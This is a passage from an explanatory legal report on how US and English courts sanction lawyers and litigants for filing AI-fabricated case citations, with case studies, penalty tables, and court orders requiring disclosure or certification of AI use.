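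| Appellate Rule 46(c) (conduct unbecoming a lawyer) | No fixed state of mind; serious carelessness can be enough | Discipline, including fines |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 (prolonging a case) | Recklessness in some circuits, bad faith in others | The extra costs and fees |
| Inherent power (abuse of the court's process) | Usually bad faith | Fines, fees, removal from the case, dismissal |

The First Circuit's reading fits the text of Rule 11 better. The Second Circuit's reading has an odd result for false citations, because a judge who discovers an invented case that the opponent missed must find more than the opponent would have had to prove. But it protects a lawyer who made an honest mistake and would have withdrawn the brief if asked.

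Section 1927 is the least useful of these powers against a single bad brief. It applies when a lawyer "multiplies the proceedings" unreasonably and vexatiously, so the false citation must have made the case longer. Elrod recalls in *Fletcher* that her court had canceled a § 1927 penalty against another lawyer at the same firm because the false allegations in his suit came to light early. The reply brief in that appeal misstated the law of sanctions. It cited one decision as reversing a § 1927 penalty that the decision had affirmed, and it attributed to another a sentence about the need for "a specific finding of bad faith" that does not appear in it.

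### Why *Mata* needed bad faith

Castel had to find bad faith because he had raised sanctions himself and his court is in the Second Circuit. If Avianca had served a sanctions motion in March 2023, carelessness would have been enough, but Schwartz and LoDuca could have avoided a penalty by withdrawing their brief within 21 days.

*Park v. Kim* is stronger support than the better-known *Mata* for the idea that a lawyer breaks the law simply by filing unchecked AI output. Much of Castel's evidence of bad faith in *Mata* came from the lawyers' later conduct. The Second Circuit referred the lawyer in *Park* to its disciplinary panel for failing to check whether her argument was valid, and an appeals court does not need proof of bad faith to do that.

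### *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*

In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines, Inc.* (2026), the Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer without proof of bad faith. Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer representing herself, sued Frontier after she missed an overbooked flight, claiming that the gate agents had discriminated against her. She lost and appealed. Her brief of January 2025 cited seven cases that ChatGPT had made up and misrepresented two real ones. Frontier's lawyers noted in passing that they could not find several of the cases, and in September the judges ordered her to explain. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) quotes her answer. She had made an argument and asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support it. It gave her a plausible case name with an invented argument, which she assumed was accurate.

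Under Rule 38, the judges wrote, the test is whether a lawyer's conduct, viewed objectively, shows "intentional or reckless disregard of the attorney's duties to the court". They held that Amarsingh was reckless because she had completely failed to confirm that her cases existed and supported her points. They did not find that she had meant to mislead them, and they appreciated her candor, but they rejected her attempt to blame Frontier and the court's clerks for not alerting her sooner. She had to pay Frontier $1,000, and the court sent its order to Maryland's disciplinary authority.

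Amarsingh said she noticed no risk, which would ordinarily make her negligent rather than reckless. The Tenth Circuit could still call her reckless because its test depends on how far she fell short of her duty, not on what she was thinking. Under this test, judges don't have to guess what a lawyer knew about chatbots, but they use the word "recklessness" for gross carelessness, even though it suggests something worse.

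The judges based the penalty partly on how new lawyers' use of AI was in January 2025. That was generous, since *Mata* had been decided nineteen months earlier. Nine days after the *Amarsingh* ruling, Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, it no longer was. As the risk becomes better known, a lawyer's claim not to have noticed it becomes harder to believe, and conduct that a judge might have called negligent in 2023 looks reckless in 2026.

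*Amarsingh* is not binding precedent, though other courts may cite it. Justice Neil Gorsuch denied her application for a stay in May, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Kusmin Amarsingh, Applicant v. Frontier Airlines, Inc.* (2026). A court that finds carelessness doesn't have to impose a penalty. Four days after ruling against Amarsingh, the Tenth Circuit (2026) only warned a lawyer in an immigration case who had relied on one apparently fabricated decision.

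### When an appeals court looks for bad faith

Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, set a lower bar for Rule 38, which in the Sixth Circuit covers even an inadvertently frivolous appeal. Two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, had filed briefs containing more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. Bush distinguished an appeal that nobody could win from one that might have had some merit but was argued frivolously. The invented cases put this appeal in the second group, so having some sound legal points did not help the lawyers.

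But Rule 38 allows only costs and legal fees. Bush also wanted to fine the lawyers, which required him to use the court's inherent power and find bad faith. His circuit's test for bad faith requires that the case is at least partly meritless, that the lawyer knew or should have known this, and that the lawyer had an improper motive. He held that any reasonable lawyer should know a case is meritless if its only support is imaginary. He found an improper motive because the lawyers had tried to force a result that the law did not allow.

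Taken alone, this reasoning would make almost any unchecked brief an act of bad faith, since every brief seeks a result and a fabricated authority never justifies that result. The lawyers' later conduct makes the finding easier to accept. When the court asked who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations, they answered none of the questions. They called the order void because the court's clerk had signed it, and accused the judges of harassment.

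In *Fletcher*, Elrod relied instead on Rule 46(c), which lets appeals courts discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". She held that a lawyer's failure to check her brief, which led her to misstate the law repeatedly, met that description. Elrod also used the court's inherent power, and counted the lawyer's misleading explanations as a further reason to do so.

### Professional rules

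Lawyers also answer to the authorities that license them. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules, which are binding only where a state adopts them. Two of these rules matter most for false citations. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and a lawyer can break it by being careless. Model Rule 3.3, the duty of candor, forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected.

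The duty of candor forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements to a court. The Model Rules define "knowingly" as having actual knowledge, which a disciplinary body may infer from the circumstances. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot has therefore not broken the duty of candor, though the lawyer has been incompetent. A lawyer who learns that a cited case is invented and stays silent does break that duty. The Texas candor rule also uses the word "knowingly", and Elrod cited it in *Fletcher* alongside broader Texas rules against frivolous arguments and misrepresentation.

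The ABA's ethics committee applied these duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It advised lawyers to understand the limits of the tools they use and to match the amount of checking to the tool and the task. For court papers, it said lawyers must review the output, including every citation, and correct errors before filing. The committee added that even an unintentional misstatement to a court can count as misrepresentation under Model Rule 8.4(c), which doesn't include the word "knowingly". That reading is open to dispute, because the rule lists misrepresentation beside dishonesty, fraud and deceit, which all suggest intent. The opinion is advice, and state authorities can disagree with it. Some have addressed AI in their own rules. According to Colorado Politics, the Colorado Supreme Court amended its professional rules to warn lawyers about violations they might commit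 by misusing AI.

The ABA's Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions suggest how severely to treat a lawyer who has given a court false material:

| Standard | The lawyer's state of mind | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 6.11 | Intended to deceive the court, with serious actual or potential harm | Disbarment |
| 6.12 | Knew the material was false and did nothing about it | Suspension |
| 6.13 | Was negligent in determining whether it was false | Reprimand, which is public |
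| 6.14 | Was negligent once, with little or no harm | Admonition, which is private |

These are starting points, and a disciplinary body then considers other facts, such as earlier misconduct or remorse. The Standards use three states of mind (intent, knowledge and negligence), so recklessness has no level of its own. A lawyer like Amarsingh would probably fall under 6.13. A lawyer who strongly suspected that a case was invented and chose not to check would be harder to place. The outcome would depend largely on whether the disciplinary body treated deliberate avoidance as knowledge, as Castel did in *Mata*.

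### England

English courts have a similar range of powers. Sharp (2025) set them out in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a judgment on two cases. In the first, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man who wanted temporary housing. One of them, *El Gendi*, carried the citation number of a real case about a charity's business rates. Forey had also written that the law required the council to house her client while it reviewed his case, although the statute says only that it "may". When the council's lawyers asked about the cases, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as cosmetic errors.

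The mildest power Sharp described is public criticism, which she thought would rarely be enough on its own. A court can also make a wasted costs order, which requires a lawyer to personally pay expenses their conduct caused the other side. Negligence is enough for such an order. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law center that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Sharp wrote that a lawyer who files false citations should usually expect the court to refer them to their regulator, whether or not they knew the citations were false. The barristers' code is also stricter than the American duty of candor on this point, because it forbids misleading a court "knowingly or recklessly".

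A lawyer is in contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, only if they knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. The most serious offense, perverting the course of justice, carries a maximum sentence of life and applies to people who deliberately use false material to interfere with a case. Sharp mentioned one barrister who went to prison for 12 months for arranging, without AI, to put a fake authority before a court.

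Forey denied having used AI to find the cases. Sharp reasoned that Forey was in contempt if she had included fake cases deliberately, or if she had used AI and then untruthfully denied it in a signed statement. Forey suggested that she might have read AI-written summaries in search results without realizing it, in which case her denial could have been honest. Sharp gave this little weight because nobody had produced evidence that the fake cases came from such a summary. She held that the case met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because Forey was very junior and there were questions about her training. Sharp warned that this decision was not a precedent.

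The solicitor in the second case in *Ayinde* was at fault even though the false citations came from his client, whose legal research he had relied on. The client had used AI tools and was suing two financial companies for £89.4 million. Eighteen of the 45 citations sent to the court were to nonexistent cases. Sharp wrote that lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI also have a duty to check it.

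Grimshaw (2026) applied *Ayinde* in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, a small dispute over the return of goods. The appeal papers cited real cases with wrong numbers or for points they did not support, and still contained advice addressed to the lawyer, such as "your client was a litigant in person". The solicitor, Mahmood Hussain, had reviewed a paralegal's work without verifying the cases. Grimshaw referred him and the firm's director to their regulator but declined to start contempt proceedings, finding "a reckless disregard for ensuring accuracy" but no deliberate attempt to mislead.

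That distinction isn't clear-cut, because a solicitor who doesn't care whether a citation is right may have no honest belief in it, and Sharp's test for contempt would then apply to him. Grimshaw also described the conduct as probably negligent, and he accepted Hussain's explanation that he had meant the summaries to be checked before filing. On those facts, the outcome was probably right however Grimshaw described the conduct.

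Other English cases have raised the same issues since *Ayinde*. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited two fake cases to the High Court. In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath*, a woman representing herself cited AI-generated authorities, and a High Court judge warned that any lawyer who had helped her could face contempt proceedings, according to Solicitor News' *Judge warns lawyers over AI-fabricated citations in LiP case*. A lawyer therefore can't count on avoiding responsibility by having the client sign.

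### One unchecked brief

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a brief, reads it for style and files it in a trial court. One of the cases it cites is invented, but the lawyer believes it is real. When the judge asks about the case, the lawyer falsely claims to have read it in a law library. The table shows which powers to impose sanctions apply to the brief alone and which apply once the lawyer has also lied.

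| Power or rule | Unchecked brief | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | Yes, unless the lawyer withdraws it in time | Yes |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own motion | Depends on the circuit | Yes |
| § 1927 | Unlikely | Yes, if the lie prolongs the case |
| Inherent power | Usually not | Yes |
| US duty of competence | Yes | Yes |
| US duty of candor | No | Yes |
| English wasted costs order | Yes, if the other side lost money | Yes, if the other side lost money |
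| Referral to an English regulator | Likely | Yes |
| English contempt of court | No | Yes |
| Perverting the course of justice | No | Possible in the worst cases |

If an appellant had filed the same brief in a US appeals court, Rule 38 could apply even before anyone lied, but only if the false citation was serious enough to make the appeal frivolous. Rule 46(c) could apply to the lawyer for either side.

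The "usually not" for inherent power is the least certain entry. Castel found that LoDuca acted in bad faith from the first filing because he had checked nothing, and Bush inferred an improper motive partly from the fake cases themselves. A judge who followed either approach could also punish the honest lawyer in this example.

Lawyers often fail to act on a warning about a citation, which falls between an honest mistake and a lie. In *Ayinde*, the council's letter had told the law center's chief executive, Victor Amadigwe, that the five cases could not be found. Sharp saw no reason to suspect him of deliberately misleading the court, but she referred him to his regulator because his response was inadequate. In the United States, a warning doesn't by itself prove knowledge under the duty of candor, but knowledge becomes easier to infer the longer a lawyer leaves the citation in place without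 looking it up.

A later lie can also be easier to prove than what a lawyer believed when filing. The lawyer in *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh, at first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" for her false quotations and did not mention AI. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

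## What courts have done to those responsible

American judges set penalties for false citations case by case, without a fixed schedule. Published rulings range from a few sentences of criticism to an order that stops a lawyer from practicing.

### Warnings

The mildest response is a rebuke in a public opinion. Danuta Dec, a Polish citizen, went to court over the US government's refusal to waive a rule that kept her from getting a visa. Her lawyer's brief to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, cited two nonexistent cases and included a made-up quotation. All three were in the section on the standard of review (how closely an appeals court examines the decision under appeal), and both sides agreed on that standard.

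At the hearing in February 2026, the lawyer could not explain the citations. She later wrote that she was "way too technologically challenged" to use AI and had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. She apologized and called it her own error. In *Dec v. Mullin*, Brennan (2026) admonished her and imposed no other penalty. The court found her denial plausible because the errors were few and mostly supported an undisputed point. Lawyers do reuse such passages, so her account is believable, but AI may still have written the passage originally.

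The Fourth Circuit admonished a Washington, DC, lawyer earlier the same month over citations to nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fourth Circuit Admonishes DC Lawyer Over Nonexistent Case Cites* (2026).

### Fines

Small fines are common. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the Northern District of Alabama listed penalties from earlier AI cases. Seven were fines, and the largest in each case was between $1,000 and $5,000, with a median of $1,500. She picked the cases as illustrations, so the median is only a rough guide. Some later fines have been much larger, such as the $10,000 fine in *Noland*, but severe penalties also attract the most attention.

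A magistrate judge in Indiana recommended a $7,500 penalty for a lawyer whose brief contained faulty AI-generated citations, but the district judge reduced it to $2,000 in May 2026. Konnath (2026), in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, reports that the district judge pointed to recent guidance from the Seventh Circuit.

Heather Hersh's $2,500 fine in *Fletcher* was small for what she had done. Robert Fletcher had sued two companies, saying that someone had stolen his identity and opened a car-finance account in his name. The trial judge found that his lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had hardly investigated the claims, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay the companies about $33,000. Hersh, the firm's managing attorney, appealed against that order and filed a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. One of the five was that nobody had served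 a formal motion for Rule 11 sanctions in the case, although one of the companies had.

In December 2025 the judges sent Hersh a list of all 21 errors and asked how she had checked her brief. Her first answer was evasive, so they asked more questions. She then said she had used AI only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Elrod did not believe her. Two of the services she had blamed for the quotations were AI products, and a bad case summary could not explain a false statement about her own client's case. Elrod thought it likely that Hersh had also used AI to write her first answer to the court.

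The Fifth Circuit has said that a warning may be enough for a first offense if the lawyer meant no harm and has already apologized. Hersh could not benefit from this because a Texas magistrate judge had found in June 2025 that she acted recklessly in another case. The judge did not fine her, but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine. Hersh swore that her firm had since discussed diligence and candor, and about three months later she filed the *Fletcher* brief. The appeal still succeeded, and in January 2026 the court canceled the $33,000 order, partly because Jaffer had not had enough opportunity to defend himself.

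### Paying the opponent's fees

A judge can also make the filer pay for the other side's work, which often costs more than a fine. Bush (2026) imposed both a fine and this kind of payment in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, where the lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli had cited invented cases in appeals over an incident at a Tennessee city's 2022 fireworks show. The city suggested in a footnote to its brief that some of their citations were not genuine, and the judges began to check. They counted more than two dozen false statements, excluding typing errors and anything arguable. The lawyers had cited a 2022 decision, *Jones v. Hamilton County*, for the rule that people without lawyers are not subject to § 1927, the statute on prolonging a case. No such 2022 decision exists, and in a 2023 decision with that name, the court upheld a § 1927 penalty.

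Bush ordered Irion and Egli to pay their opponents' legal fees for all three appeals, double the ordinary costs, and $15,000 each to the court. He set the fines this high because the misconduct spanned three appeals and smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate".

The court held the lawyers' refusal to answer its questions against them, along with their disciplinary histories. Tennessee's Supreme Court had censured Egli in 2017 for a lack of candor. In August 2025, while the two were still writing these briefs, a federal trial court suspended Irion for five years for lying to it. Some of the appeals challenged earlier sanctions. Bush did not penalize their client, Glenn Whiting, because there was no evidence that he had taken part, but noted that courts now view the cases of the lawyers' clients with skepticism.

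Courts sometimes fine clients as well as lawyers. In the New York case *LeTennier*, the court fined a lawyer $5,000 for false citations. It then fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

### Losing the case

The toy company Flycatcher sued a group of sellers, including Affable Avenue, for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. Joel MacMull, who was seeking dismissal for another defendant, noticed the errors and emailed Feldman a list of them. Feldman asked MacMull to check his next draft. He also falsely said he had already told the court about them, so MacMull told the court himself.

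According to Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Feldman then responded to an order to explain himself by invoking the scribes of ancient Assyria and contrasting his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*. He attributed a quotation to the *Mata* opinion that came from a law firm's article about it. In August, while waiting for his hearing, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. He testified that he had run the first brief through three rounds of AI review and had not checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he had not had time to go.

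On February 5, 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable. The company lost without a ruling on its defenses, and the court would decide later how much it owed. Before ending a case in this way, judges in her court consider five questions:

- whether the misconduct was in bad faith
- how much it harmed others
- whether it was part of a pattern
- whether the person corrected it
- whether it is likely to happen again

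Failla answered all five questions against Feldman and gave particular weight to the pattern. Later in 2026 she ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the false citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Failla described misconduct by Feldman, but his client lost the case. The law generally holds clients to what their lawyers do, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out that Affable can presumably sue Feldman for malpractice. That may not help much, because Affable would normally have to show that it would have done better with a competent lawyer, and then collect from Feldman. Failla could have removed Feldman and given Affable time to hire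 someone else, which would also have stopped his false citations. She wrote that she had considered lesser penalties, but did not explain why removing him would have been inadequate.

A person without a lawyer can lose a case over their own false citations. Rashonna Moore accused her employer, an Oklahoma city, of race and age discrimination. The trial judge dismissed her federal claims because she had complained to the federal employment agency too late. On appeal, she cited eleven cases that the judges could not find and two real ones that did not support her points. Asked to explain, she replied more than two weeks late, blamed differences in citation formats, and cited another nonexistent case in support.

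In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit dismissed Moore's appeal as a sanction for false citations. This made little practical difference, because the court had also ruled against her for failing to address in her brief that her complaint was late. The court did not fine her, but in any future filing there she must state under penalty of perjury whether she used AI, and confirm that every case she cites exists. The judges warned that they might dismiss other appeals for false citations alone, whether or not the person appealing has a lawyer.

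The Seventh Circuit was more encouraging in January 2026, when it sent another unrepresented plaintiff's civil rights case back to the trial court. *7th Circ. Cautions Pro Se Litigants To Avoid AI-Induced Errors* (Bott, 2026) reports that the court saw "great promise" in AI for people who cannot afford a lawyer, but reminded them not to misrepresent anything in their filings.

### Removal from the case

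In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge removed three lawyers from the case over five false citations. They worked for Butler Snow, a large firm that was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points about the exchange of evidence, then added them to two motions without looking them up. William Cranford signed and filed the motions after checking Reeves's changes only for grammar and typing errors. William Lunsford, who led the team, allowed his name to appear on both. The prisoner's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court.

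Three days after Manasco demanded an explanation, the lawyers admitted what had happened and apologized. Lunsford had first asked her to excuse him from the hearing, which she took as a sign that he did not understand how serious the matter was.

Manasco removed the three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to their licensing authorities, instead of imposing the fines of one or two thousand dollars they might have expected from earlier cases. She gave them ten days to send her order to every lawyer in their firm and to the client, opponent and judge in each of their pending cases. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite." She did not suspend them, partly because an outside law firm's review of their other filings had reassured her.

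Butler Snow had pointed out that real cases supported everything the fake ones were cited for. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and gave it no weight. She reasoned that a lighter sanction would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to use AI without checking its output.

EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* argues that sanctions for false citations must be proportionate and consistent with earlier decisions. This argument is strongest for Cranford and Lunsford, who did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT. Removing the lawyers, unlike entering a default judgment, at least lets the client keep its case. Manasco found that Dunn would suffer no real hardship, because the Alabama Attorney General's office had other lawyers ready to take over. A client with fewer resources, such as John Farris, could suffer more.

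### Suspension

On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four nonexistent cases while representing a security company in a suit against the city. A federal judge told her to produce the cases or explain why she could not. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases, from different courts or years or with slightly different names. She admitted only when the judge questioned her that she had used AI and could not find the original four.

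The judge found that she had also misrepresented seven other cases and fined her $7,500. She agreed to pay the fine over two and a half years at $250 a month, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

The false citations were only one part of the case against her. The complaint covered five client matters, and she owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, including $625,000 to a couple who had sued her for malpractice. The fine for the false citations was about 1% of that total. Her suspension doesn't show, then, that citing four invented cases is enough to get a lawyer suspended. Irion's five-year suspension was for lying to a court.

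### What makes a penalty heavier

| Case | Errors | Response once caught | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dec* | 2 invented cases, 1 invented quotation | Apologized, denied using AI | Public warning |
| *Fletcher* | 16 invented quotations, 5 other misstatements | Evasive | $2,500 |
| *Whiting* | More than two dozen | Refused to answer | $15,000 each, opponents' fees, double costs |
| *Moore* | 11 invented cases, 2 misrepresented | Cited another invented case | Appeal dismissed |
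| *Flycatcher* | 14 invented cases, then more false citations | Evasive, partly untrue | Client lost the case; lawyer paid nearly $39,000 |
| *Johnson* | 5 false citations | Admitted it and apologized | Removal from the case |
| Wilson | 4 invented cases, 7 misrepresented | Admitted it only under questioning | $7,500, later suspension for this and other misconduct |

The number of errors seems to affect penalties most within a single court. Two months after *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit fined another immigration lawyer $5,000 for filing two briefs "riddled with" ChatGPT's fabrications, according to Sawicki (2026), in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the court also referred the matter to the Illinois disciplinary commission. The pattern does not hold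 across courts. Hersh made 21 errors and paid $2,500, while three lawyers in Alabama were removed from their case over five.

Harm to the client also affects the sanction. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) compares *Dec* with *Farris*, where the court denied the lawyer his fee and removed him from the case. Neither court found bad faith, but the errors in *Farris* delayed a criminal appeal for a defendant who could not afford a lawyer, while those in *Dec* did not affect the result.

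Some evidence supports the common warning to lawyers that courts punish lying about a false citation more severely than the citation itself. Elrod said candor would probably have helped Hersh, and Brennan was lenient toward Dec's lawyer after her apology. The fines on Manasco's list give weaker support. The lawyers in *Mata* and in a California case, *Hayes*, first defended their fake cases as real and were fined $5,000 and $1,500, respectively. In the other five cases, where the lawyers admitted the problem promptly, the largest fines were between $1,000 and $3,000, and two of those were higher than the fine in *Hayes*.

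The same judge will probably punish an evasive lawyer more than a candid one. But some judges are stricter than others, so a candid lawyer can still do worse than an evasive one, as Reeves did compared with Hersh. It is also hard to isolate the effect of lying, because the lawyers who lied often made more errors or repeated them. Lying can also increase the bill by making more work for everyone else. Much of the work behind Feldman's $39,000 would have been unnecessary if he had withdrawn his brief when MacMull first wrote to him.

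### Whether sanctions deter

Manasco and Bush both inferred from the steady flow of new cases that small fines do not work. The inference is weak, because nobody knows how many false citations there would have been without the fines. For the same reason, the slower growth of Charlotin's database in 2026 does not show that sanctions work.

Simple arithmetic gives a better reason to doubt small fines. Take the earlier illustration, in which looking up 27 citations costs $360 and reading the cases costs $3,600. A lawyer who cares only about money will check the brief if

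chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > cost of checking

The table shows how likely the penalty would have to be.

| Penalty | Chance needed to make looking up the cases worthwhile | Chance needed to make reading them worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 24% | Never worthwhile |
| $2,500 | 14% | Never worthwhile |
| $15,000 | 2.4% | 24% |
| $39,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

On these assumptions, a $2,500 fine could be enough to make a lawyer confirm that the cases exist but not read them, even if the court caught every error. In practice, lawyers have more reason to check than the fine alone gives them, because a public ruling can drive away clients, a referral can threaten their license, and those who bill by the hour can often charge the client for the checking.

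The arithmetic also holds only if the lawyer weighs the risk, and many don't. Reeves had the firm's warnings, a rule that required written permission to use AI for research, and access to Westlaw. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that there was any AI output, so they would have looked up the cases only if they routinely checked every citation, however large the fine for misusing AI. Harsh rulings may do more good by frightening firms into requiring such checks. After Manasco's first order, Butler Snow said it would have someone confirm that every authority exists and is accurate before each filing.

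Sanctions and warnings don't stop everyone. Hersh filed the *Fletcher* brief soon after a judge had warned her, and Feldman kept citing nonexistent cases while facing a sanctions hearing. But a lawyer who learns from a first penalty doesn't appear in a second ruling, so these examples can't show how often penalties work. Pfefferkorn's count of five lawyers with more than one case can't show this either, because some of them may have filed the second document before a court penalized them for the first. Researchers could get a better estimate by checking the citations in later filings by every lawyer sanctioned in one year.

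## Court orders on disclosing AI use and certifying citations

Courts impose sanctions only after a false citation has caused trouble. Since 2023, many American judges have also told filers in advance what they must do or say if they use AI. Some judges issue standing orders, which apply to every case before them, and some courts have adopted local rules that apply to cases before all their judges.

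### Disclosure, certification and bans

Judges ask for more than disclosure in these instructions, though people often group them together as "disclosure rules". In *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, Scott Palk, chief judge of the federal trial court in western Oklahoma, requires anyone who prepares a document with generative AI (AI that produces text or other content on request) to say so in the document and name "the specific AI tool that was used".

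Palk also requires a certification, a signed statement that a person checked the AI-drafted parts, "including all citations and legal authority". Some courts require the check but not the certification. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires AI-generated text to be "verified as accurate by a person responsible for the document".

A few judges have gone further and banned AI. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* describes an order in the Western District of North Carolina that requires lawyers to certify with every brief "that AI was not used to help prepare the brief".

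A lawyer can obey a rule requiring disclosure of AI use and still cite an invented case, because the rule doesn't require checking the citations. In a certification, the filer vouches for the citations, and a court could ask every filer for one, whether or not they used AI.

### The Fifth Circuit's rejected rule

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the best-known early order in May 2023, while *Mata* was still before Judge Castel. When they first appeared in a case, lawyers had to certify that they would not draft filings with generative AI or that a human would check anything it drafted. Because they signed at the start, the certificate was a promise about future filings and did not confirm that anyone had checked a particular one.

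By November 2023, at least 14 federal trial courts had some kind of AI rule, according to LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers* (2023). That month the Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to propose one. The proposed rule would have required every filer to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting the document or that all the generated text "has been reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The court could have struck the document and penalized the signer if the certificate was false.

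Elrod later counted 13 public comments on the Fifth Circuit proposal, although the compilation of them lists 16 commenters. Carlton Fields, a Florida law firm that had barred generative AI from its own legal work, wanted the court to do the same. Its chief executive, Gary Sasso, pointed out that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write a brief and ask a first-year associate to confirm that the cited cases existed and said what the brief claimed, without anyone looking for cases that hurt the client's position or for a better argument. Sasso was right that checking a brief's citations cannot reveal what is missing from it. Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, objected that the words "a human" did not require the reviewer to be a lawyer or someone under a lawyer's direct supervision.

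Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, and the law professor Maura Grossman suggested a rule that didn't mention AI and required all filers to certify that "all citations and legal analysis has been reviewed for accuracy". This would have covered a paralegal's typing error as well as a citation invented by a chatbot, without anyone having to define AI.

Many commenters thought the court needed no new rule because existing rules already required accurate filings. The certificate could also cause "satellite litigation" (side disputes about a lawyer's use of AI rather than the case itself), according to an article in Texas Lawbook.

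The judges dropped the proposal in 2024. In the Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, they reminded lawyers to check their filings carefully and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct. The notice cites Rule 6(b)(1)(B) of the appellate rules as the source of the lawyers' duties, but the judges almost certainly meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which Elrod names in *Fletcher*.

Elrod recalled in a 2026 opinion that the court had considered existing rules sufficient to deter misuse of AI, but she wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". *Fletcher* shows that a court can punish a lawyer for false citations without a special AI rule, but it does not show that existing rules prevent such citations. It is also unclear whether the rejected certificate would have prevented more of them.

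### Judge Wang's order in Colorado

Nina Wang, a federal trial judge in Colorado, issued one of the most detailed orders, the *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025), which took effect on December 1, 2025. Every filing must contain a statement about the "use, or non-use" of generative AI, signed by everyone who contributed to the drafting. If they used it, each must certify that the filer or another person reviewed all AI-drafted language for accuracy, even if someone edited it later, and that all cited authorities exist. One of Wang's sample certificates names ChatGPT and states that the client knew about and agreed to its use. Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the filer can correct and refile it.

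Requiring every contributor to sign would help in cases like *Lacey v. State Farm*, where the signer doesn't know that a colleague used AI. Under Wang's order, the lawyer who used AI to write the outline for Lacey's brief would have had to disclose that use or sign a false statement.

In April 2026, Wang rejected a constitutional challenge to her order in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*. The plaintiff argued that the order forced him to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and violated his rights to due process and equal protection. He also said it violated the legal protection for work product, the material people prepare for a lawsuit. Wang wrote only that the arguments were "without merit".

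The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) gives a fuller answer to the free-speech objection. Courts have long required lawyers to include word counts, lists of cited authorities and, in briefs by outside groups, the sources of funding, and a statement about AI is hard to distinguish from these. The work-product objection deserved more of an answer, because the choice of tool and the client's consent to it reveal something about how the lawyer prepared the case. Since Wang was ruling on her own order and gave no detailed reasons, other judges may not find *Hessert* very persuasive.

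### Rules for whole courts and states

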